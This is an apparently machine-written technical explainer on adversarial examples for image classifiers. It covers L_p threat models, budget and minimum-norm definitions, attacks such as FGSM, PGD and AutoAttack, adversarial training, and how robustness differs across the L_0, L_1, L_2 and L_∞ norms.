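# Adversarial examples and the L_p-norm threat model: what it means to give every input dimension the same budget

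## What is an adversarial example, formally?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within some limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, but spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognisers fail in the same way. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the picture with a different one, and a changed answer would not be a failure. Researchers most often set the limit with an L_p norm, which measures the size of the change written as a list of numbers, and allow any change up to a fixed size.

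The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled "panda". They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would worsen the network's answer, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. On the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints both pictures.

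### Classifier, loss, perturbation, budget

The input x is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and y is its correct label. A classifier f gives x one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss L(f(x), y) grows as the classifier does worse on y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that f gives to the correct class. It is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and about 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

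A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length as x, and the attacker submits x + δ. The threat model states what the attacker may do. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer), capabilities (which changes to the input) and knowledge (the model's internals, or only its outputs). Capabilities are the part that matters here. They fix a perturbation set S(x), the set of all perturbations open to the attacker at the input x, and under an L_p threat model that set is

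S(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }.

The number ε is the budget. In the panda case the norm is L_∞, the largest change to any single entry, and ε = 0.007. Usually every pixel value in x + δ must also stay within its legal range.

The set S(x) of allowed perturbations does not have to be an L_p ball. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) start from any "threat function" d(x, δ) that assigns a non-negative number to each perturbation δ at each input x, and let S(x) contain every δ with d(x, δ) ≤ ε. The L_p model is the special case d(x, δ) = ‖δ‖_p, which does not depend on x.

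### The budget form and the minimum-norm form

The main definition gives the attacker a fixed budget and asks for the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S(x).

Call this the budget form. The other common definition, the minimum-norm form, has no budget and asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f predicts a class other than y at x + δ.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they used a minimum-norm form. They picked a wrong label and looked for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that made the network output it, with all pixel values staying between 0 and 1. They could not solve that exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss measured against the wrong label, and searched over the weight. *Adversarial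 robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which attacks a network that locates objects in CT scans, also defines an adversarial example by the smallest perturbation, but then uses a fixed bound because the smallest perturbation is hard to find. Dong and colleagues point out that both the minimum-norm and fixed-bound problems are usually intractable, and that every practical attack approximates one or the other.

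Let ρ(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction at x. Zhao (2026) calls this distance the local robust radius in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory. If f is right about x, an error is possible within any budget larger than ρ(x) but not within a smaller one. Solving the minimum-norm form once therefore answers the yes-or-no question for every budget.

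The standard score for a model is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that f classifies correctly at x + δ for every δ in S(x). Suppose a classifier gets five test images right, and their radii are 0.002, 0.005, 0.012, 0.02 and 0.05. At a budget of 0.007, three of the five stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.03 it is 20%. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against budget because, in their tests of 16 defended models, which of two defences was more accurate could depend on the budget. A robust accuracy cannot be interpreted without its ε and norm, and reporting it at a single ε can mislead readers about which model is better.

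Nobody can verify the "for every δ" condition by testing perturbations one at a time. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which uses the common L_∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, notes that one cannot search the entire ball of allowed perturbations. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and new attacks can only lower that bound. A certificate, which proves that the prediction stays the same throughout the set, gives a lower bound.

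### Why high loss is not the same as an error

The budget form maximises the loss, while robust accuracy counts errors, and the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause an error even when another perturbation within the budget does. The following numbers illustrate an example from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). A classifier has 1,000 classes, and two perturbations are within the budget. Under perturbation A, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.0011, one rival 0.0009 and every other class 0.001. The correct class still has the highest probability, so there is no error, but the loss is 6.8. Under perturbation B, it gives the correct class 0.4999 and one rival 0.5001, which is an error with a loss of only 0.69. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks A and wrongly concludes that the image is safe.

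A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct answer because the correct class then has more than half of the probability, but a high loss does not guarantee a wrong answer.

Attackers maximize the loss instead of the error because the error is either 0 or 1 and stays the same under almost every small change to the input, so it gives an attacker no direction in which to change x. The loss has a slope nearly everywhere, and attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) follow that slope uphill and step back into S(x) whenever they leave it. Maximizing the loss also makes sense for security reasons. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues observed that a defender can defeat an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold a little. A sensible attacker therefore wants a confident mistake,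 and the budget form comes much closer to that than the minimum-norm form does.

Robey and colleagues propose a replacement that keeps the slope but removes the mismatch. For each wrong class j, they define a margin, the score of j minus the score of y, which is positive exactly when j beats the correct class. The attacker maximises this margin for each wrong class and keeps the largest result. An adversarial example exists in the set exactly when the largest possible margin is positive. Their attack, BETA, matched AutoAttack, a strong and much more elaborate attack that many researchers use as a standard test, on the best robust CIFAR-10 models. However, the equivalence holds only for exact maxima, which nobody can compute for a deep network. The attack also needs one search per wrong class, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a problem with 1,000 classes.

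### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training puts the budget form inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem over the model's parameters θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues valued the formula because if the inner maximum is close to zero, no allowed perturbation fools the model, whichever attack produced it. To test whether the inner maximum can be found in practice, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They concede that isolated, much higher peaks could still exist. Against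 the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

Robey and colleagues argue that training on loss-maximising perturbations guarantees no improvement in robustness. This is consistent with the promise of robustness from such training, which applies when the worst-case loss is nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 the loss was far from zero. Each error has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, so a model that errs on 54% of attacked images has an average worst-case loss of at least 0.37. In that range, the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause an error, and training on it may not protect against one that does. How much this reduces robustness in practice has to be measured. Robey and colleagues' own training method reaches robustness comparable to the standard method's rather than clearly better,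 although it avoids robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on new data to fall late in training.

### Where the definition came from

The problem is older than deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) recounts that work from 2004 onward, beginning with Dalvi and colleagues, showed that a spammer could get past a linear spam filter with a limited number of changes to an email. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues extended these evasion attacks to non-linear models, mainly targeting detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker lowers the detector's suspicion score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance d_max of the original file. This is already a budget constraint, but they wanted the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or cost, such as the number of words a spammer can alter before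 the message stops making sense.

Szegedy and colleagues brought the question to deep image classifiers later in 2013, using distance as a proxy for what a person can see. They found hard-to-notice adversarial examples for every network and every sample they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search for a smallest perturbation with a single step of fixed L_∞ size. This made attacks fast enough to use during training, which cut one MNIST network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then gave the general objective, which leaves S(x) open in principle, and used an L_∞ ball in their experiments. They left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

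### The label that never moves

Both forms assume that the correct label is the same at every point of the perturbation set, because the loss L(f(x + δ), y) evaluates the model's output at x + δ against y, the correct label of x. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they compared adversarial training to asking for labels on new points from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

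Early papers gave decent reasons to assume that a perturbed image keeps the original's label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues gave a sharper argument based on precision, that if a change is so small that the camera or the file format would discard it, no sensible classifier should respond to it. But that argument covers only tiny budgets. For MNIST they used ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and argued instead that the pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without trouble. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is eight steps of an 8-bit file, which is also too large for the precision argument, so it relies on the claim that people would still give the same label.

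*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts existing definitions of adversarial examples by what each one compares the model's answer with. For example, a classifier might correctly read a handwritten 3 that an allowed perturbation then turns into an actual 8.

| Definition | x + δ is adversarial if the answer there differs from | Model answers 8 | Model answers 3 |
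|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the model's answer at x | adversarial | not adversarial |
| Corrupted instance | the correct label of x | adversarial | not adversarial |
| Error region | the correct label of x + δ | not adversarial | adversarial |

The budget form belongs in the corrupted-instance row. Diochnos and colleagues show that all three definitions agree if the model is right about x and the correct label does not change within the set, a condition they call "truth proximity". Without it, the definitions can disagree completely. For example, a classifier that is correct on every input has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, but still has them under the other two wherever the set crosses a true class boundary.

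Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) explains that it usually can't be measured because nobody has labels for the perturbed points. The fixed-label definition needs only the existing test set. Zhao's July 2026 monograph still defines an adversarial example by comparison with the original label y, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes prediction change as a common definition while noting that it omits the ground truth.

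Other authors write the assumption into the definition as a requirement. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) judges a model against a reference classifier, such as human vision, and excludes any perturbation that changes the reference's own answer. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) likewise requires x and the changed input to belong to the same class according to a ground truth that stands for human judgement. Muthukumar and colleagues give the fullest version. For them δ is an adversarial perturbation at x only if

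1. x + δ lies inside the domain of valid inputs,
2. x + δ has the same true label as x, and
3. the model misclassifies x + δ.

Condition 2 rules out label-changing perturbations, so neither of the model's answers in the table would count against it. But like the error-region definition, this condition requires knowing the true label at x + δ.

Muthukumar and colleagues use the standard definition of robust accuracy, which compares a classifier's predictions across all of S(x) with the label of x and leaves out condition 2. They state that it measures stability rather than correctness. In one of their examples, x is a photograph of a rose hip. If the perturbation set is large enough to include a picture of something else, a classifier gets a perfect score there only if it labels that picture a rose hip too.

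## How do the common L_p norms limit an attacker differently?

An L_p threat model has two settings, the budget ε and the norm that measures a perturbation against it. Nearly all research uses one of four norms. For a perturbation δ with one entry per pixel value:

- L_0 is the number of entries that differ from zero.
- L_1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values.
- L_2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
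- L_∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry.

The perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has an L_0 size of 2, an L_1 size of 0.07, an L_2 size of 0.05 and an L_∞ size of 0.04.

L_0 is a count and not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation should double its size but leaves the count the same. Values of p between 0 and 1 break a different rule, the triangle inequality, which requires that the size of a sum never exceed the sum of the sizes. At p = 1/2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1, but their sum (1, 1) has size 4. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, build a certified defence for these fractional values of p. They describe the fractional threat models as soft versions of L_0, in which the attacker can change some pixels entirely and others slightly, with slight changes using less of the budget. They knew of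 no such attacks in practice.

### What each budget allows

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 for L_1, 0.5 for L_2 and 8/255 for L_∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the input has d = 3,072 dimensions.

An L_0 attacker with a budget of k can change up to k pixel values to any valid value. This usually leaves a few obvious specks on an otherwise unchanged image. Some researchers count whole pixels instead, so changing all three colours of a pixel counts as one change. If an image had only two pixel values, the perturbation set for k = 1 would be a cross made of the two axes.

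An L_1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, and the attacker chooses how to divide it. With a budget of 12, the attacker can change 12 pixel values from 0 to 1, or move 3,060 of the 3,072 values by 1/255, one step in an 8-bit file. In two dimensions, the set of allowed perturbations is a diamond with its corners on the axes.

In two dimensions, the set of perturbations allowed under L_2 is a disc. The norm squares each change before summing, so a large change to a single entry uses a disproportionate share of the budget. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to one entry, or a change of 0.009 to every entry, which is a little over two 8-bit steps. In the second case, the changes add up to 27.7.

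An L_∞ attacker with a budget of eight 8-bit steps can change every pixel value by that much at once. Each value has its own limit, so leaving one unchanged doesn't allow a larger change to another. With only two pixel values, the allowed images form a square, and its corners, where both values have changed by the full budget, are the points furthest from the original image in Euclidean distance.

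### The best single step, and the dual norm

A linear classifier is the simplest case for seeing how an attacker should use each budget. It computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w, and the sign of the score decides between two classes. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i, whatever the image x is. The attacker wants to maximize that sum.

Under L_∞, the attacker moves every entry by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each entry contributes ε|w_i|, so the total is ε‖w‖_1. Under L_1, each unit of budget used on entry i contributes |w_i|, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the entry with the largest |w_i|, for a total of ε‖w‖_∞. Under L_2, a vector of fixed length has the largest product with w when it points the same way as w, so the attacker uses δ = εw/‖w‖_2, for a total of ε‖w‖_2.

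For example, take w = (4, −3) and ε = 0.1. The best L_∞ perturbation is (0.1, −0.1), which raises the score by 0.7. The best L_2 perturbation is (0.08, −0.06), which raises it by 0.5, and the best L_1 perturbation is (0.1, 0), which raises it by 0.4.

In each case the largest possible change is ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L_1 and L_∞ are dual to each other, and L_2 is its own dual. L_0 has no dual norm in this sense. An L_0 attacker changes the k entries for which the weight times the room left in the legal range is largest.

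The dual norm also gives the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, which is |w·x + b| divided by ‖w‖_q. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) applies this formula to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through. Such a network is linear within a region around each image. If the formula places the nearest decision boundary inside that region, the distance it gives is exact. Otherwise, no perturbation smaller than the distance to the region's edge can change the classification.

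Goodfellow and colleagues used the L_∞ case to explain why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, an L_∞ perturbation of size ε can change the score by up to εmn, so the maximum change grows in proportion to the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. If all weights are the same size, the maximum change grows with the square root of n under L_2 and does not grow under L_1. On logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, their L_∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

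This effect depends on more than the size of the perturbation. Random noise of the same L_∞ size has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector, because its contributions cancel out on average. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise of ±ε on each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

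Over a short distance, a deep network's loss is roughly linear: L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where the gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Replacing w with g gives the best single step under each norm, and Zhao proves the general version for any L_p norm.

| Norm | Best single step | Predicted rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | ε on the entry with the steepest slope, with that slope's sign | ε‖g‖_∞ |
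| L_2 | εg/‖g‖_2, the normalised gradient | ε‖g‖_2 |
| L_∞ | ε · sign(g), the full budget on every entry | ε‖g‖_1 |

The L_∞ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the L_2 step as a closely related later method. In practice, an L_1 step that uses a budget of 12 must change at least 12 entries, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. The attacker changes the entry with the steepest slope as far as possible, then the next steepest, and so on.

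### From one step to projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the linear approximation, which gets worse with distance. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2018 survey reports that FGSM caused error rates of about 63–69% for budgets ranging from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. Sixteen times the budget brought the attacker almost nothing, which suggests that a single long step wastes most of it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that an iterative version with many smaller steps works better. PGD is this iterative version with a random starting point. It works as follows:

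1. Start from x plus a random perturbation within the set.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a small step in the best direction for the chosen norm.
3. If the perturbation is now outside the set, replace it with the nearest perturbation inside. This is the projection.
4. Move any pixel value below 0 or above 1 back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, usually for tens or hundreds of steps.

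Under L_∞, the projection clips each entry of the perturbation δ to the range from −ε to ε. Suppose the budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, each step is 2, and the gradient is always positive. A pixel value of 100 rises to 108 in four steps and stays there, while a pixel value of 250 stops at 255, the largest valid value. Under L_2, the projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖_2 if its L_2 norm exceeds ε, so with ε = 0.5 the perturbation (0.6, 0.8) shrinks to (0.3, 0.4).

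L_1 needs more care in both the update and the projection. Changing one entry per step is slow, so Croce and Hein's L_1 attack on CIFAR-10 moved the 10% of entries with the steepest slopes, about 307 of them. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) describes an exact projection that handles the budget and the legal range together. The method subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every entry, sets any entry that would pass zero to zero, clips the rest to the legal range, and adjusts the amount until the total meets the budget.

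An L_1 attack with an added per-entry limit can fail on most images if it enforces that limit only at the end. Shirian and colleagues added a limit of 16/255 per entry to an L_1 attack called FMN. When they clipped the result after the attack finished, it fooled the network on 3.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly. When they enforced the limit at every step, it fooled the network on 92%, because the attack could move the budget removed by clipping to other pixels.

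### What AutoAttack adds

PGD has settings, such as the step size and the loss, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust. AutoAttack removes the choices. As Scionis and colleagues describe it, it runs a fixed sequence of four attacks with no parameters to tune:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a second loss that compares the class scores directly and does not change if the network multiplies all its scores by a constant.
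- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients, so it can still work when a defence makes the gradients useless.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Later attacks run only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so testing a model that is easy to fool takes little compute. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the average number of passes through the network per image under L_∞ ranged from 192 to 6,691.

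AutoAttack's estimates are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they are tighter for some norms than others. Scionis and colleagues built ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, with up to 12,000 passes per image, and tested them on 13 defences they had not used to design the ensembles. Under L_∞, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average. Under L_2, the new ensembles were stronger by 1.5 points on average, and they cut the estimate for one ImageNet model from 20.3% to 15.5%. Researchers have tested L_∞ most, so its estimates probably need the least correction.

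### Converting one budget into another

The L_∞ perturbation with the greatest L_2 length has every entry at ε or −ε, and its length is √(d · ε²) = √d · ε. The other conversions come from the same kind of argument:

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖_2.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an L_∞ budget of 8/255 permits a perturbation with an L_2 size of up to √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L_2 budget of 0.5. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, so the same L_∞ budget permits an L_2 size of up to 12.2. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues give the usual budgets as 40 for L_1, 3.0 for L_2 and 4/255 for L_∞. That L_∞ budget permits an L_2 size of up to 6.1, about twice the L_2 budget.

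The L_2 set includes perturbations outside the L_∞ set, such as changing a single pixel value by 0.5, or about 127 steps of an 8-bit file. Croce and Hein show that for p < q, neither set contains the other exactly when ε_p lies between ε_q and d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q. The customary budgets meet this condition for every pair of norms on both datasets, so at these budgets, robustness under one norm does not by itself guarantee robustness under another.

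Other combinations of budgets do not satisfy it. *S2O* (2026) tests a defence on CIFAR-10 against L_1, L_2 and L_∞ attacks together, once with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 2/255 and once with 12, 1.5 and 8/255. With the first budgets, every perturbation in the L_∞ set has an L_2 size of at most 0.43, so the L_2 set contains the whole L_∞ set. A model that resists every L_2 perturbation of size up to 0.5 therefore also passes the L_∞ test.

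Converting a robustness guarantee from one norm to another is a poor substitute for testing under the second norm, because the budget can change by a factor of up to √d. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends a theory about L_2 perturbations to L_1 and L_∞ by rescaling the budgets in this way. The conversion is valid, but on CIFAR-10 it turns a guarantee at an L_2 budget of 0.5 into an L_∞ guarantee of only 2.3/255.

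### Does robustness under one norm carry over to another?

An attacker with budget ε can change a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the dual norm of its weights, so two classifiers can be equally robust to one L_p attacker but not to another. Take two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, each with weights whose absolute values add up to 1. Classifier A spreads its weight equally over all 3,072 pixel values, and classifier B puts it all on one. An L_∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move either score by at most 0.031. An L_1 attacker with a budget of 12 can move A's score by at most 0.004 but B's by up to 1, the full range of one pixel value. The two classifiers look the same in an L_∞ test, although B is 256 times as exposed to the L_1 attacker. Training against an L_∞ attacker may not fix this. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for logistic regression, such training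 amounts to subtracting ε‖w‖_1 from the margin by which the model gets an answer right, and this penalty is the same for A and B.

In 2019, Croce and Hein attacked ordinarily trained networks on four image datasets, using small budgets (2, 0.1 and 2/255 for L_1, L_2 and L_∞ on CIFAR-10). None of the adversarial examples from the L_1 attack lay within the L_∞ budget, and none from the L_∞ attack lay within the L_1 budget.

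Robustness certificates carried over poorly from L_∞ to L_2. On MNIST, one training method produced a network with a proven error rate of at most 4.4% under L_∞ at 0.1. Under L_2 at 0.3, attacks fooled the same network on only 2.8% of images, so it may well have been robust, but the verification method could not certify a single image.

Croce and Hein cite earlier work in which L_∞ adversarial training gave no protection against attacks in other norms, but their own empirical results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, L_∞ adversarial training reduced the error rate under L_1 attack from 61.0% to 39.6%, but on a dataset of German traffic signs it raised that rate from 60.5% to 64.0%.

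Their remedy uses the fact that a linear classifier's boundary is flat. If the L_1 set and the L_∞ set both lie on the safe side of it, so does every point on a line segment between them. The region made up of these points contains an L_2 ball with a radius of about √(ε_1 · ε_∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for L_1 and 8/255 for L_∞, that radius is 0.61, which is more than the usual L_2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that withstands both the L_1 and L_∞ attackers at these budgets therefore also withstands the L_2 attacker.

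For ReLU networks, the argument holds only within a linear region, so Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes the region's edges and the decision boundaries away from each training image in both L_1 and L_∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, this gave a proven error rate of at most 64.6% under all three norms together, where most other methods gave no guarantee. But it raised the error rate on unaltered images to 47.0%, from 23.3% with ordinary training.

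The 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues covers 30 defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for six of the CIFAR-10 models, estimated on 1,000 images with the comparison's strongest ensembles. Each model is listed by its first author's name.

| Model | Trained against | L_1, ε = 12 | L_2, ε = 0.5 | L_∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, ResNet-18 | L_∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
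| Rade, ResNet-18 | L_2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang | L_∞ | 10.4% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Jiang | L_1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini | L_1, L_2 and L_∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Zhong | L_0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The two Rade models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture. The one trained against L_2 instead of L_∞ scores 13 points lower under L_∞ and 39 points higher under L_1. The L_∞-trained models do well at the customary L_2 budget but very poorly under L_1. This fits the claim by Dong and colleagues that the robustness of adversarially trained models generalises to threat models they were not trained for, since their tests covered only L_∞ and L_2. Zhong's model ranks first of the 20 under L_0 but has almost no robustness under the other norms.

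Rankings also change with the budget. Under L_2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places as Scionis and colleagues varied ε. At an L_2 budget of 0.5, Wang's model beats Maini's by 11 points, but Maini's does better at larger budgets. To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, but they still need a separate ranking for each norm. The model that ranks first under L_∞ is in the bottom half under the other three norms.

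On ImageNet, three models from one group rank near the top under all four norms, although they were trained only against L_∞ attacks. So L_∞ training can produce broad robustness, but an L_∞ score is not enough to tell whether it has. Two other ImageNet models have almost the same robust accuracy under L_∞ (45.3% and 46.1%) but very different robust accuracy under L_2 (4.8% and 25.6%). *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar gap for ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. The models' robustness under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points below their L_∞ robustness, and L_∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L_1 attacks.

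An L_1 attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones. Shirian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the large changes contribute to an attack's success by capping the change to any single pixel value. They used L_1 budgets of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 20 on ImageNet. These budgets are well below the customary ones. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, attacks with a cap of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their success. The largest change to a pixel value fell by a median of 80%, and the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many pixel values.

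For one ImageNet network, capping the change to each input dimension at 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate only from 89% to 85%. The capped perturbations are within the customary L_∞ budget and use at most half of the customary L_1 budget. Their L_2 size is at most √(20 × 4/255), or 0.56, far below the customary 3.0. Against an undefended network, a single perturbation can therefore satisfy all three limits, and the choice of norm matters little.

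A cap on the change to each input value matters more once a network has had adversarial training. Against two networks trained to resist L_∞ attacks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, the L_1 version of APGD kept 95% of its success only with no cap. This would be expected if L_∞ training removes the weaknesses that many small changes exploit and leaves those that need a few large ones. However, a second L_1 attack, SLIDE, lost none of its success on the ImageNet network under a cap of 4/255, though even without the cap it fooled that network on only 6% of images, against 21% for APGD.

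## In what exact sense does an L_p budget treat all dimensions alike?

An L_p budget treats all dimensions alike in the sense that an attacker can shuffle a perturbation's entries and flip any of their signs without using more of the budget. This is because every L_p norm depends only on the entries' absolute values, not their order. For example, (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) and (0, 0.04, 0, 0.03) have the same size under every L_p norm.

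In an image, changing the pixels of a dog's face uses as much of the budget as making the same numerical changes to pixels scattered over the lawn behind it. Wang and Bovik (2009), writing about comparing signals, call squared error "memoryless" because one can work out each sample's error without looking at any other sample.

Suppose someone shuffles the pixel values of every test image in the same way and adds a first layer to the classifier that undoes the shuffle. The images would look like static to people, but the classifier's robust accuracy would be the same as before under every L_p norm and at every budget, because each allowed perturbation of an original image has a shuffled counterpart of the same size.

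### Which linear maps preserve the norm

The L_2 norm has much more symmetry, because any rotation preserves Euclidean length. For example, a rotation can turn (0.3, 0.4) into (0.5, 0), and both have an L_2 size of 0.5. The same rotation lowers the L_1 size from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises the L_∞ size from 0.4 to 0.5.

For every p other than 2, the only linear maps from the space to itself that preserve the L_p norm are combinations of reorderings and sign flips. Nathaniel Johnston states this theorem in the blog post *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* and credits it to Chang and Li (1992) and Li and So (1994). *Restricted Isometries in Finite-Dimensional $\ell^p$-Spaces* (Dalfollo-Daley, Delfín and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a familiar consequence of the older Banach–Lamperti theorem. *The p-norm of some matrices* (Nagisa, 2022) gives a short proof. For p between 1 and 2, let S be an n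 × n matrix that preserves the L_p norm.

1. S turns the vector with a single 1 in position j into its own j-th column, so every column has L_p size 1. The p-th powers of the entries' absolute values add up to n over the whole matrix, and no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value.
2. The transpose of S preserves the dual norm L_q, where q is greater than 2. By the same reasoning, the q-th powers also add up to n.
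3. For a number strictly between 0 and 1, the q-th power is smaller than the p-th power. The two totals can agree only if every entry is 0, 1 or −1.
4. Each column, and each row, then has exactly one entry that is not 0. Such a matrix only reorders coordinates and flips signs.

For p greater than 2, S and its transpose swap roles. At p = 2 the dual norm is L_2 again, so step 3 compares a number with itself and rules nothing out. Johnston proves the cases p = 1 and p = ∞ directly.

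Dalfollo-Daley and colleagues show why the pixel axes are special for every finite p except 2 by comparing ‖a + b‖^p + ‖a − b‖^p with 2‖a‖^p + 2‖b‖^p, where a and b are perturbations and all norms are L_p. Under L_2 the two sums are always equal. For any other finite p, they are equal exactly when a and b have no changed entry in common. Under L_1, for example, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) give 4 for both sums, but a = b = (1, 0) gives 2 for the first and 4 for the second. A linear map that preserves the norm must therefore send perturbations with no changed entry in common to perturbations that also have none in common, so it cannot blend pixel values as a rotation can.

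### Coordinates, directions and inputs

Critics of the L_p threat model often run together three different kinds of uniformity:

- Equal treatment of coordinates: reordering the entries or flipping their signs does not change the size.
- Equal treatment of directions: the budget allows the same Euclidean length in every direction.
- The same set at every input: S(x) does not depend on x.

| Threat model | Coordinates alike | Directions alike | Same set at every input |
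|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 | yes | yes | yes |
| L_1, L_∞ and every other p | yes | no | yes |
| A norm with unequal weights on the pixel values | no | no | yes |
| L_2 with a budget that varies from image to image | yes | yes | no |

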